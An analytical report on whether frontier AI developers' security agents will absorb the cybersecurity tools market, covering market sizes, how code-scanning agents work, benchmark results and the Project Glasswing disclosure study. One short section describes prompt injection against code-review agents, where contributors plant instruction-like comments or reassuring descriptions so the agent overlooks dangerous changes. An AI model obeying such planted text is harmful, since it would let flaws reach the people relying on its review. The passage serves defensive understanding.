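# Whether frontier AI developers will absorb the market for specialized cybersecurity tools

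## What the cybersecurity market sells and what absorption would mean

Cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computers and networks, and limiting the harm when they get in. Most organizations buy much of this protection from security vendors, companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks that mainly sell security products. Since early 2026, these vendors have also faced competition from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers now sell security agents, which are AI models given tools and a goal to carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a flaw in a program. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell such agents, and they also sell models to the vendors they compete with.

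AI developers absorb a product category when its revenue or customer relationships pass to them from the security vendors. The likelihood of this depends heavily on the category, because security products do very different jobs. Gartner, a technology research firm, lists 95 categories of IT security product on its review site, but seven broad groups cover most of what an ordinary company buys.

### One company's defences, from code to incident

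An insurer with a few thousand staff might write its own claims website, run it on rented servers and give its claims handlers laptops.

Because of a programmer's mistake, the page that displays a claim doesn't check who is requesting it, so a customer can read a stranger's medical file by changing the claim number in the address bar. This is a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as a script that steps through every claim number and saves the results. A patch is the corrected code.

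To catch such mistakes before release, the insurer buys code scanning, or application security testing. Spotlight's *How does Gartner define the Application Security Testing market in 2025?* reproduces Gartner's definition, which covers products that evaluate source code, test a program while it runs and inspect its supply-chain components, mostly open-source libraries written by others. Static analysis searches source code without running it, traditionally using fixed rules. According to the practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, such rules catch exposed passwords and outdated encryption but often miss broken access control, which was the insurer's mistake. Libraries are easier to check because a tool can compare them with the public list of CVEs, the standard identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities. The insurer may also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for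 each valid vulnerability report. None of this helps much against a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers already exploit when it becomes public. Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security compete in this part of the market.

Good code can still run on a misconfigured server. If an administrator leaves a backup of the claims database open to the internet, anyone who finds it can read it without an exploit. Cloud security tools look for such errors by checking the settings of the insurer's cloud account, and some also protect the programs that run there.

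A thief with an employee's password may not need to exploit any flaw. Identity products keep a record of who works at the insurer and what each person may open. They require a second proof of identity at login, block logins that break the rules, and place tighter limits on administrators' accounts.

Suppose the thief gets through and runs a password-stealing program on a claims handler's laptop. The next defense is endpoint protection, which Spotlight's *How does Gartner define the Endpoint Protection market in 2026?* describes as software agents on each device that connect to central analytics and management consoles. ("Agent" here means an ordinary program, not an AI agent.) The agent on the laptop sends the vendor telemetry, a stream of records showing which processes started, which files changed, and which addresses the machine contacted. It can also kill the malicious process or cut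 the laptop off from the network. Firewalls and related network products act on traffic, blocking connections between the laptop and the outside world or between internal systems.

By now the identity system, the laptop and the firewall each hold some of the evidence. Central log analysis, or security information and event management (SIEM), gathers records from these and other sources, converts them to a common format, raises alerts and keeps the history for investigators and auditors. In its July 2026 overview of this market, Gartner (2026) calls SIEM a "configurable system of record" for security events. An analyst can search these records and see that the odd login, the laptop alert and a large outgoing transfer belong to one intrusion.

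Many organizations cannot staff a security desk around the clock, so they pay a managed detection and response firm to monitor their systems. They also hire consultants to plan their defences and incident responders to deal with attacks that get through.

The table compares the seven groups. Its last column comes from a Gartner forecast of 24 September 2026, whose figures appear in Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade*. The amounts for code scanning and identity are calculated backward from the 2027 size and growth rate in Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI*.

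| Category | What the customer buys | Data required | Advises or acts | Typical sellers | 2026 spending (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanning (application security) | Reports of flaws in programs, often with a suggested patch | Source code, lists of libraries, sometimes a running test copy | Advises | Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk, Black Duck | about 9.7 |
| Cloud configuration | Checks on rented servers, storage and permissions | Cloud account settings and inventories | Mostly advises; some products block attacks | Wiz, Orca Security, Palo Alto Networks | 16.6 |
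| Identity | Login, permissions, control of administrator accounts | Staff directory, roles, login records | Acts | Okta, SailPoint, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks | about 23.5 |
| Endpoint | A protective program on every laptop and server | Telemetry from each device | Acts | Microsoft, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne | 21.3 |
| Network | Firewalls and controlled remote access | Live traffic | Acts | Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Check Point, Zscaler | 27.0 |
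| Central log analysis (SIEM) | A searchable store of events, with alerts | Records from all the products above | Mostly advises; can trigger automated responses | Splunk, Microsoft, IBM, Elastic | 11.2 by 2030 |
| Human services | Monitoring, incident response, consulting, installation | Access to the customer's systems and tools | Both | Google's Mandiant, Zscaler's Red Canary, consultancies | 93.5 |

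Errors matter more for a newcomer selling products that act than for one selling products that advise, because a wrong decision by an endpoint or identity product can stop an entire insurer from working, while a wrong report from a code scanner wastes a programmer's afternoon.

### Where the money is

Gartner's total for 2026 is $247.5 billion of end-user spending on security software ($126.9 billion, including $9.0 billion from households), network security ($27.0 billion) and services ($93.5 billion). Services are consulting, professional services and managed security, according to a Gartner (2026) forecast for Australia. About $56 billion of the total falls outside the six table rows that have a 2026 figure. This remainder covers log analysis, consumer antivirus, data protection, threat intelligence and $18.3 billion of miscellaneous software, including $3 billion for securing AI systems.

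By this measure, code scanning accounts for about 4% of security spending. That overstates its share, because Gartner's application security line includes $4.1 billion of vulnerability assessment, which largely means checking installed systems for known CVEs. The remaining $5.6 billion is a little over 2% of security spending.

The first agents compete for those two cents. Anthropic released its scanning tool as a preview in February 2026, under the name Claude Code Security. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviewed the market category by category. It concluded that the direct effect was on static analysis and neighbouring categories, and that endpoint, identity, cloud and network products were largely unaffected. The research firm Forrester reached much the same view in *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse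 In Cybersecurity*, noting that CrowdStrike, whose shares had just fallen on the news, does not analyse code.

Both judgements concern one early product. Forrester's analysts also predicted that the same developers would automate triage and detection, the sorting and investigating of alerts. That work falls partly in the services row, which is nearly ten times the size of the application security row and consists largely of spending on people's time. If models can do a good part of an analyst's job, developers could win far more revenue from services than from scanners. IDC, a third research firm, predicts that by 2028 AI agents will triage 80% of alerts in most security operations centres. The prediction appears on a page that sells conference sponsorships, and it doesn't specify whose agents they will be.

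Other estimates differ widely from Gartner's total. IDC's *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026* (Perini and Soltysik, 2026) puts the year's spending at $308 billion. IDC's newer figure of $361.9 billion for 2027, up 12.4%, implies about $322 billion for 2026. Cybercrime Magazine's *Global Cybersecurity Market Forecasts From Cybersecurity Ventures, Forrester, Gartner* (2026) lists $200 billion from Forrester and $522 billion from Cybersecurity Ventures, the magazine's publisher. Steve Morgan, the publisher's founder, argues that its number is higher because much security spending is never recorded as such. Gartner's own figure for 2026 stayed between $244.2 billion and $248.2 billion through four quarterly updates, so the large disagreements are about what to count.

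The sources agree somewhat more on proportions than on totals. Perini and Soltysik also give software more than half of the market, and they assign more than half of software to identity, endpoint and security analytics. Forrester's *Global Cybersecurity Spending To Exceed $300B By 2029* uses eight segments that nearly match the table's, with data security added. The sources disagree about services. Resilient Cyber cites Jay McBain, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, for the claim that services revenue is now twice that of products, while in Gartner's forecast products outsell services by about five to three. If AI mainly replaces security labour, the amount of revenue it could capture is therefore very uncertain.

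### Four outcomes that go by one name

People who say that AI companies will absorb cybersecurity may mean any of four outcomes, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

Replacement is the simplest form of absorption. The insurer lets its scanner subscription lapse because an agent inside its programmers' coding tool now does the job. Evidence of replacement would be falling annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, at the code-scanning vendors, together with rising paid use of the AI developers' agents for the same work. Both are needed, as vulnerability management shows. Gartner expects that segment to grow 15.7% in 2026, but Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* found its three listed specialists well behind that rate in their latest quarters, with Qualys growing 11%, Tenable growing 9.5% and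 Rapid7 shrinking 2.5%. The post suggests that endpoint and cloud platforms may be taking the work. Those platforms belong mostly to other security vendors, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not gain from the specialists' loss.

A developer can also supply the model for a product that another company sells. The insurer keeps its contract, support line and dashboard, but a frontier model now reads the code. Resilient Cyber expects the surviving vendors to be those that use frontier models as infrastructure rather than build competing models. This arrangement is visible in supply agreements and in vendors' published lists of subcontractors that handle customer data. It is the mildest of the four outcomes because the vendor keeps the customer and most of the revenue.

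A frontier developer could also absorb part of the market by buying a company that makes security tools. Forrester's analysts expect niche security companies to end up as acquisitions that extend larger platforms, and Google's purchase of Wiz fits that description. Completed deals are easy to spot, but they count as absorption only if the buyer is a frontier developer. Palo Alto Networks bought the identity company CyberArk in February 2026, and Proofpoint is buying Varonis, a data security company, for $6.3 billion. Both deals concentrate the market without moving any of it to a frontier developer.

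The last possibility is that the vendor keeps its place in the market but the developer takes most of the profit. Suppose a vendor collects $100 a year from a customer and spends $25 to deliver the product, including $5 on model use, so it keeps $75. If its model bill rises to $45 and competition stops it from raising prices, it keeps only $35, though its ARR is unchanged. The sign of this shift is a falling gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivery, while ARR holds steady or grows.

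That sign can be misleading too. A vendor may temporarily accept thin margins to win customers, and the developer may pass most of the $45 on to its chip and electricity suppliers. The squeeze also depends on the vendor having no alternative supplier. Resilient Cyber reported in February 2026 that 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, which suggests that many buyers have an alternative, though paying both suppliers does not make it easy to replace one with the other in a finished product.

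Public accounts show only part of the market. The 17 listed vendors in Software Strategies Blog's sample have combined revenue equal to about 23% of Gartner's figure for the market. The sample leaves out private companies, most service firms and Microsoft.

### Google and Microsoft

Microsoft's absence raises a problem of definition, because some companies are in both the AI and security businesses. Microsoft sells AI models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud. It also sells Defender for endpoints and Sentinel for log analysis, and Forrester's analysts recall that it added Defender to licences large companies were already buying. On PeerSpot, the review site behind *Top 30 Cybersecurity Categories by Buyer Activity*, Defender draws 11.0% of buyers' attention in endpoint protection, compared with 7.5% for CrowdStrike's Falcon, though these figures measure interest rather than sales. Google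 trains the Gemini models and owns Mandiant and Wiz. It has also built CodeMender, an agent that uses Gemini and older program-analysis techniques to find and repair flaws.

A workable test for absorption is whether an AI model now does the job that the customer used to pay a vendor for. A customer that drops a code scanner because a Gemini agent repairs the code meets this test, but one that drops CrowdStrike because its Microsoft licence already includes Defender does not, since that is long-standing rivalry between platforms. Counting all security spending at Microsoft and Google would mean that absorption was well under way years before any model could find a serious vulnerability, while counting none of it would exclude Google's CodeMender, which does the same kind of work as Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. Sentinel with an AI assistant that sorts the alerts is an intermediate case,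 and Microsoft's revenue from it would not show how much the assistant contributed. Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to assess because neither had an older security business whose sales could confuse the count.

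## How AI agents find and fix flaws in code

A code-scanning agent is a language model running inside a harness, a program that lets the model open files, search them, run commands and keep notes, and that carries written instructions about what to look for. The insurer's claims page is a convenient test of what such an agent adds to older scanners. Cut down to its essentials, the page's code might read:

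```python
@login_required
def show_claim(request, claim_id):
    claim = db.query("SELECT * FROM claims WHERE id = ?", claim_id)
    return page("claim.html", claim)
```

The first line blocks anyone who has not logged in. The third fetches the claim whose number appears in the address bar, and the fourth displays it. No line checks whether the claim belongs to the customer requesting it.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes many conventional static analysis rules as looking for data that flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive "sink", an operation that is dangerous if an outsider controls its input. Here the claim number travels from the address bar to the database, but the question mark is a placeholder that stops the database from treating the number as a command. A rule against malicious database commands therefore rightly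 raises no alarm. The four lines are sound, but a fifth line that checks who owns the claim is missing. Whether that line is needed depends on what the records are, since the same code would be fine on a page listing the insurer's branch offices. A security team could write a rule that every function reading the claims table must call an ownership check, but the team would first have to recognize that claims need one.

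### From repository to patch

An agent starts with the repository, which stores a program's source code and every past change, or commit. A large program rarely fits into a model's working memory, so the agent searches for entry points such as login pages, opens the files behind them and follows the calls from one file to the next. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a customer can connect up to eight repositories to one project, and the first scan may take minutes or hours. Later scans focus on new commits.

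The agent then writes a threat model, which OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes as a record of what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The insurer's threat model might record that customers log in over the public internet, that each customer may see only their own claims, and that claims handlers may see all claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers edit the threat model, which is useful because it may be incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can miss how a company deploys the program because it writes the threat model from the code. For example, if a gateway in front of the insurer's website already checked that customers own the claims they request, the repository might not show it.

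The agent then forms a hypothesis. Suppose it has also read the function that lets customers download letters, and that function does call an ownership check. Given the threat model, the difference between the two functions suggests that a logged-in customer could read another customer's claim by changing the number.

An attacker may still be unable to reach the suspected flaw, for example because `show_claim` is leftover code that no web address leads to, or because an earlier layer blocks the request. To check reachability, the agent traces the route an outsider's request would take and looks for anything that stops it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) places this check before gathering evidence and writing a patch.

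The agent can then test a reachable flaw in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can attack a copy of the program without harming anyone. It creates two customer accounts, logs in as one and requests the other's claim. If it receives the other customer's medical file, the flaw is confirmed. The products differ most at this step. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) explain in *Now in preview* that Google's CodeMender builds and runs exploit code in a sandbox that the customer manages. Codex Security tests findings in a sandbox where it can, and does better if the customer supplies a working environment. Anthropic says Claude critically reviews its own findings in several stages before anyone sees them. This is easier to arrange than a sandbox test, but the review can repeat a mistake that running the program would expose.

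Much of the practical difficulty is also in testing. OpenAI has published figures from an internal sprint in which more than 250 people used its latest models to find and fix flaws in the company's own systems. Agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running copy of the system, and the false-positive rate after this testing was 0.81%. That rate presumably covers only the findings that passed the test. Some of the others may also have been correct, because missing components and mismatched settings kept some tests from running properly.

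The obvious patch for the claims page, refusing any request for a claim that doesn't belong to the customer, would also lock out every claims handler. The agent therefore repeats the attack to confirm that it now fails, and runs ordinary tasks to confirm that they still work. CodeMender adds a second model that judges whether the patch disrupts existing functions. OpenAI reports that its engineers rolled back 0.53% of fixes in the sprint. It also found that some patches had been added to the code but had not reached every machine running it.

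Claude Security and CodeMender both require a human to approve each patch, and OpenAI lets the customer choose which changes to make. These products are therefore advisory in the market table's terms.

### The products and their prices

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* announced the earliest of the current commercial agents in October 2025, as a private beta running on GPT-5. Aardvark read code and ran tests much as a human researcher would, rather than relying on fuzzing (feeding a program unusual input until it breaks) or composition analysis (checking a program's libraries for known flaws). On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed it Codex Security and opened it to paying ChatGPT customers, with the first month free. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* now lists a hosted service, a plugin that keeps its findings on the user's machine, a tool that reviews proposed code changes, a command-line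 tool and a kit for building scans into other software. Some of these carry the newer Daybreak name, which also covers OpenAI's programme for giving vetted users access to cyber models.

Anthropic's product followed a similar path. Anthropic previewed Claude Code Security in February, and on 30 April *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced the new name and a wider release. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at the time, but now runs on a model from the stronger Mythos family, which Anthropic had first given to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Customers receive the findings without direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Security*, the product is still in beta for Enterprise customers, and the separate plugin for programmers uses whatever models their account already includes.

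Google has two projects in this field, and the older is Big Sleep, a research agent. In 2024, it started from a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database program, and found a loosely related vulnerability before the code went into a release, according to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The other, CodeMender, began as a research project in October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Google opened it to cloud customers as a preview in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, it handles seven major languages and their common frameworks, runs by default on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, and deletes session data after at most seven days. A version with a specialized cyber model is available only to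 governments and trusted partners.

All three companies charge by use. Claude Security customers pay for the tokens it uses, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with no platform fee. Anthropic is also giving eligible Enterprise customers up to $25,000 of free use a month for two months, ending on 31 December 2026. CodeMender's token use appears on the customer's Google Cloud bill. The closest thing to a price list for Codex Security appears to be OpenAI's *Codex rate card*, which lists rates by model for Codex tasks in general.

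Usage pricing makes an agent cheap to try but hard to budget for. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* estimates that a full scan of a large company's repository could plausibly use millions of tokens. It says that weekly scans of all the company's applications would start to make the older vendors look inexpensive.

### What half a million fixed findings measure

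At the March launch of Codex Security, OpenAI reported that the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. By 22 June, OpenAI's published totals since launch had reached over 30 million commits and more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the software had automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed.

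These numbers are good evidence of use but little evidence of recall, the share of real flaws that a scanner catches, because nobody knows how many flaws those 30,000 codebases contain. A scanner that finds 200 flaws in a program with 1,000 has a recall of 20%, while one that finds only 40 in a program with 50 has a recall of 80%. OpenAI notes that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits and takes this as a sign of low noise, but a scanner that missed most critical flaws would also produce a low figure.

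The half-million figure in particular may be too high. An automatic check can mark a finding as fixed even if the flaw was never real, or if a programmer rewrote the flagged code for some other reason. Duplicates can also inflate a count. In OpenAI's internal sprint, agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates.

Measuring recall, the share of real flaws a tool finds, requires code whose flaws are already known. OpenAI tested Aardvark on a set of such "golden" repositories, where it identified 92% of known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The announcement gave no false-alarm rate and no score for a conventional scanner on the same code. Semgrep, which sells static analysis tools, proposes a fuller set of measures in *3.5x more true positives*: recall, precision (the share of reports that are real), consistency between runs, and price per real flaw.

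### Agents against conventional scanners

The most detailed head-to-head comparison is *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers all work for Snyk, which has a stake in the result because it sells Snyk Code, a conventional static analyser. They collected 20 open-source web applications containing 108 flaws that an outside attacker could reach. Some flaws were already there, and the team planted the rest with the help of AI models. A tool generally earned credit only if it named the right kind of flaw and pointed, within two lines, to both where the attacker's input entered and where it did damage. The table shows five of the nine set-ups, with costs per application calculated from the study's totals.

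| Tool | Flaws located, of 108 | Reports filed | Model cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | none; customers pay for a licence |
| Claude Code review, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | about $8 |
| Claude Code review, Sonnet 5 | 73 | 98 | about $2 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | about $1 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | about $37 |

The gap between the top two is too small to be meaningful, but they often missed different flaws. Snyk Code found 16 flaws that Claude Code with Opus 5 missed, and Claude Code found 12 that Snyk Code missed, so together they found 101 of the 108. Three of the 108 flaws concerned who may read or change data, as on the insurer's claims page. Snyk Code found none of these, while the Claude Code set-ups each found two or three. This is the expected pattern, but three flaws are a very small sample.

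Two of the table's columns can make the tools look worse than they are. Most of Snyk Code's 336 unmatched reports were about issues the test didn't cover, such as passwords left in code, and may well be correct. Codex Security scored low largely because of the two-line rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it identified the right file for 80 flaws but typically named a line slightly above the dangerous one. A programmer could probably still use that result, but an automated patching tool might not be able to.

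Part of Claude Code's shortfall came from Anthropic's built-in instructions for the review command, which exclude one class of flaw and tell the model to report two others only at extremely high confidence. When Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with their own, the same model cost less to run and found 93 of 105 flaws in 19 of the applications, compared with 87 for Snyk Code. Anthropic could therefore close much of the gap by editing a prompt, so vendors have reason to doubt that it will last.

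Snyk fared very differently in another vendor's test. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) ran 15 scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications and scored each scanner out of 100, weighting recall nine times as heavily as precision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7, while the best of three rule-based tools, which included Snyk Code, scored 17.7. Pellew and Raza's own product, Kolega.Dev, came first with 73.0, but it falls behind Sonnet 4.6 if precision and recall count equally. Both teams published their data, so others can check the results, which depend heavily on the choice of code and scoring rule.

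University researchers have less commercial interest in the results than vendors do. Li and colleagues, at Tianjin and Peking universities, tested Codex and Claude Code alongside five specialized AI detectors and four conventional analysers on 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java. The two general agents found the largest share of these flaws. Almost all the tools had a problem with false alarms. The team classed 5,896 of 6,442 warnings sampled from 24 active projects as false, although the best tool's false-alarm rate was only 9% on C and C++ and 32% on Java. Most often, a tool had misjudged what a particular point in the program did, for instance by treating harmless data as hostile. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a smaller test of four vulnerable web plugins, found that a language model caught three of the known flaws while the free edition of Semgrep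 caught none, though better rules might have improved Semgrep's score.

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, compared agents only with one another, but their test is closer to daily work. Each of the 265 tasks presented, without any hint, a real past code change that had introduced a vulnerability into a major program such as Firefox or OpenSSL. Recall ranged from 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models, and all eight missed 23 of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported something in a file that held the flaw but had given the wrong explanation. The models caught about half of the logic errors, which agents supposedly handle well, and nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered its model's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. A harness from Anthropic raised recall by 7.7 points, at about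 ten times the cost.

These results go out of date quickly. In September 2025, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reported that Claude Code found 46 real flaws in large Python applications, but that 86% of its reports were false. A year later, in Snyk's test, about three-quarters of Claude Code's reports matched a known flaw. The two tests used different code and different answer keys, so the change may not all be progress. The Illinois study offers a cleaner comparison because it ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that the older model had missed and missed only four that it had found. Snyk's figures for Codex Security come from the older generation of models. None of these comparisons covers Claude Security running on a Mythos model, the version Anthropic's Enterprise customers now use.

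The evidence so far is relevant only to absorption by replacement, and within that, only to whether an agent could do the scanner's job. It suggests that the best agents already match a good conventional scanner on recall and find flaws that it can't, but still miss some that it catches reliably.

### The same scan twice

Another advantage of a conventional scanner is consistency, which recall figures don't measure. When Tal and colleagues ran Snyk Code twice more, a month after the main test, it returned identical findings on all 20 applications. Agents' findings can vary between runs. Anthropic tells customers that its scans are "stochastic by design" because the agent adapts its analysis each time.

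An agent's findings can vary widely between runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical runs of an agent on one version of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together they flagged 243 places in the code, but only 56 of those appeared in every run. The model was small, but stronger models vary too. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security vendor Tenable, reports that finding counts and severity rankings shifted by as much as 30% between runs. Results can also be inconsistent within a single run. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) notes that a model may stop after finding one example of a repeated mistake, so if an insurer had six pages built like `show_claim`, the model might report only one.

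Running the agent again helps, but it costs more. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of cheaper models on flaws that AI had previously discovered, 62% of the successful detections appeared in some but not all of four identical runs. In the Pillow tests, three runs recovered about 76% of everything that ten runs flagged, and five recovered about 86%, which suggests diminishing returns. The additional findings may not be real flaws, so someone must sort them.

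An auditor checking whether last month's flaw has been fixed needs a scan that would find it again if it were still there. Tenable therefore recommends rule-based tools for compliance checks and frontier models for exploration. Tenable has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells scanning tools, but the reasoning applies to any agent that might miss a flaw it found earlier, since a clean result from such an agent doesn't show that the flaw was fixed.

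Repeated scans also multiply the cost. Reviewing one change in the Illinois study cost between 2 cents and about $5, depending on the model, and $3.74 with the Codex Security plugin. Scanning a whole project can cost far more. Li and colleagues recorded a maximum of $1,248 for one project, using a specialized detector with the now-dated Claude Sonnet 3.5. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. In Snyk's test, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as Luna in the same harness and located 11 fewer flaws. Agents are also slower, which matters when a programmer is waiting. Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in eight minutes, while agents of the class shown in the table took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours.

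### Text that steers the agent

A conventional scanner ignores the meaning of code comments, but an agent interprets them, along with documentation and descriptions of changes. This text reaches the model alongside its instructions, so anyone who can contribute to a repository can try to influence the review by disguising text as instructions or simply by describing a dangerous change in reassuring terms. CSIS warned in its review of Claude Code Security that such attacks on coding agents frequently succeed, and that many existing defences stop fewer than half of the sophisticated ones. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the framing of a proposed change alone biased AI reviewers.

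Sandboxes and human approval limit what a misled agent can do, but they help less when the agent reports no flaws, because the reviewer then has nothing to approve or reject. The risk is greatest for code from strangers, such as contributions to open-source projects, and smaller for code written by a company's own staff, such as an insurer's claims website.

### Which tools agents replace, and which they use

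AI agents compete most directly with static analysers and the people who triage the analysers' reports. An agent can take over the triage without replacing the analyser. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes using a language model to triage alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, and attributes part of the success to strict instructions whose results people could verify at each stage.

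The commercial agents also accept other tools' findings. Codex Security can check reports from scanners, public advisories and bug bounties and then write patches for them, and CodeMender can import a list of flaws instead of searching for them itself. In its advice to other companies on automating their defences, OpenAI names Snyk, Semgrep and Tenable among the existing tools that agents should be able to call. Codex Security can also export its results as CodeQL queries, so a flaw that an expensive agent found once could become a rule that a cheap scanner applies to every later commit. Google's own security company, Wiz, can direct CodeMender to write and test patches.

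Whether an agent gains much from a scanner is less certain. When Tal and colleagues required Claude Code to call Snyk Code once during each review, it found 80 flaws, compared with 81 at the same effort without the scanner. Snyk Code alone had found 89, so the agent evidently left out some of the scanner's findings, perhaps because of Anthropic's reporting policy. A customer who merged the two tools' separate reports would have found more flaws but had more reports to read. That gives the scanner's vendor a reason to keep its own dashboard and contract. Many security executives expect companies to keep using a mix of vendors anyway, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews*.

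It is less clear how exposed composition analysis is. CSIS listed it among the categories most exposed to Claude Code Security, but matching libraries against CVEs needs no reasoning and must be repeated whenever a new CVE is published. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to scan code that belongs to others, including open-source projects outside their own codebase. CodeMender can analyse third-party and open-source software, so this restriction is Anthropic's choice rather than a technical limit. For now, an insurer that bought Claude Security would still want a separate tool to find newly published vulnerabilities in libraries it had already installed.

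## What happened when selected firms received a frontier model

Benchmarks test whether an agent can find flaws that researchers already know about. In April 2026 Anthropic began something closer to a field trial when it gave a small group of large organizations a model unavailable to the public. Those organizations publish many of the flaws they fix, so outsiders can see some of what changed after they received the model.

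### Project Glasswing

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, lists the partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

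IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. In October Anthropic moved the members into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security staff its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic alone chose the members. Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join because Anthropic's terms bar them from all its models. Independent bug hunters did not get Mythos Preview either. The named partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but no code-scanning specialist such as Snyk or Checkmarx, although some may be among the unnamed organizations.

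### Comparing firms with and without the model

The most detailed study of the results is Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, counted the vulnerabilities that 13 "Glasswing firms" (the twelve launch partners and IBM) disclosed in the six months before and after the launch. The average firm's monthly disclosures rose from 29 to 116.

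That rise alone doesn't show what Mythos contributed, since disclosures might have grown anyway. Difference-in-differences estimates the growth that would have happened without the model by measuring how much a group that never got it changed over the same months, then removes that change from the result. Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, ranging from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers. Their combined disclosures rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. At that growth rate, the Glasswing firms would have averaged about 36 disclosures a month. They actually disclosed a little over three times that many.

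Mosk's main estimate is lower, an increase of about 120%, or 36 extra disclosures per firm per month. It averages the firms' proportional changes, so the large increases at Microsoft and Google count no more than the change at CrowdStrike. In a second version that gives large counts more weight, disclosures roughly triple, as in the simple calculation. With only 13 treated firms, one unusual firm could distort the average, but the estimated increase stays between 100% and 139% when any single firm is left out.

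The number of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about 2.5-fold. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing ownership check on the insurer's claims page, roughly doubled, as did the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The rise does not appear to come from firms publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

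However, only about a third of the increase can be traced to the firms' own staff, whose finds rose from 4 a month to 32 at the average firm. Reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54, and flaws with no known finder from 7 to 30. If firms credit their own teams inconsistently, as Mosk believes, the true internal share is higher, but outsiders without Mythos clearly contributed a great deal.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos

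Anthropic chose large American firms with important software and skilled security teams. Difference-in-differences cancels out these lasting differences, provided that the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Mosk found no significant divergence in the months before access, and a pretend launch one year earlier produced an estimate of about zero. These checks reduce the concern about slow trends, but they cannot rule out some other change that affected only the Glasswing firms in the spring of 2026.

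Other AI tools may account for some of the flaws that Mosk attributes to Mythos access. Claude Opus 4.6, a public model released in February, was also closed to Chinese firms. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from February onward, the estimate for Mythos fell from about 120% to about 63%. The lower figure probably understates Mythos's effect, because partners were already using it in March and the February jump also includes that month's increase. CyberScoop also notes that Microsoft's own bug-hunting system, MDASH, and OpenAI's Daybreak both appeared in May.

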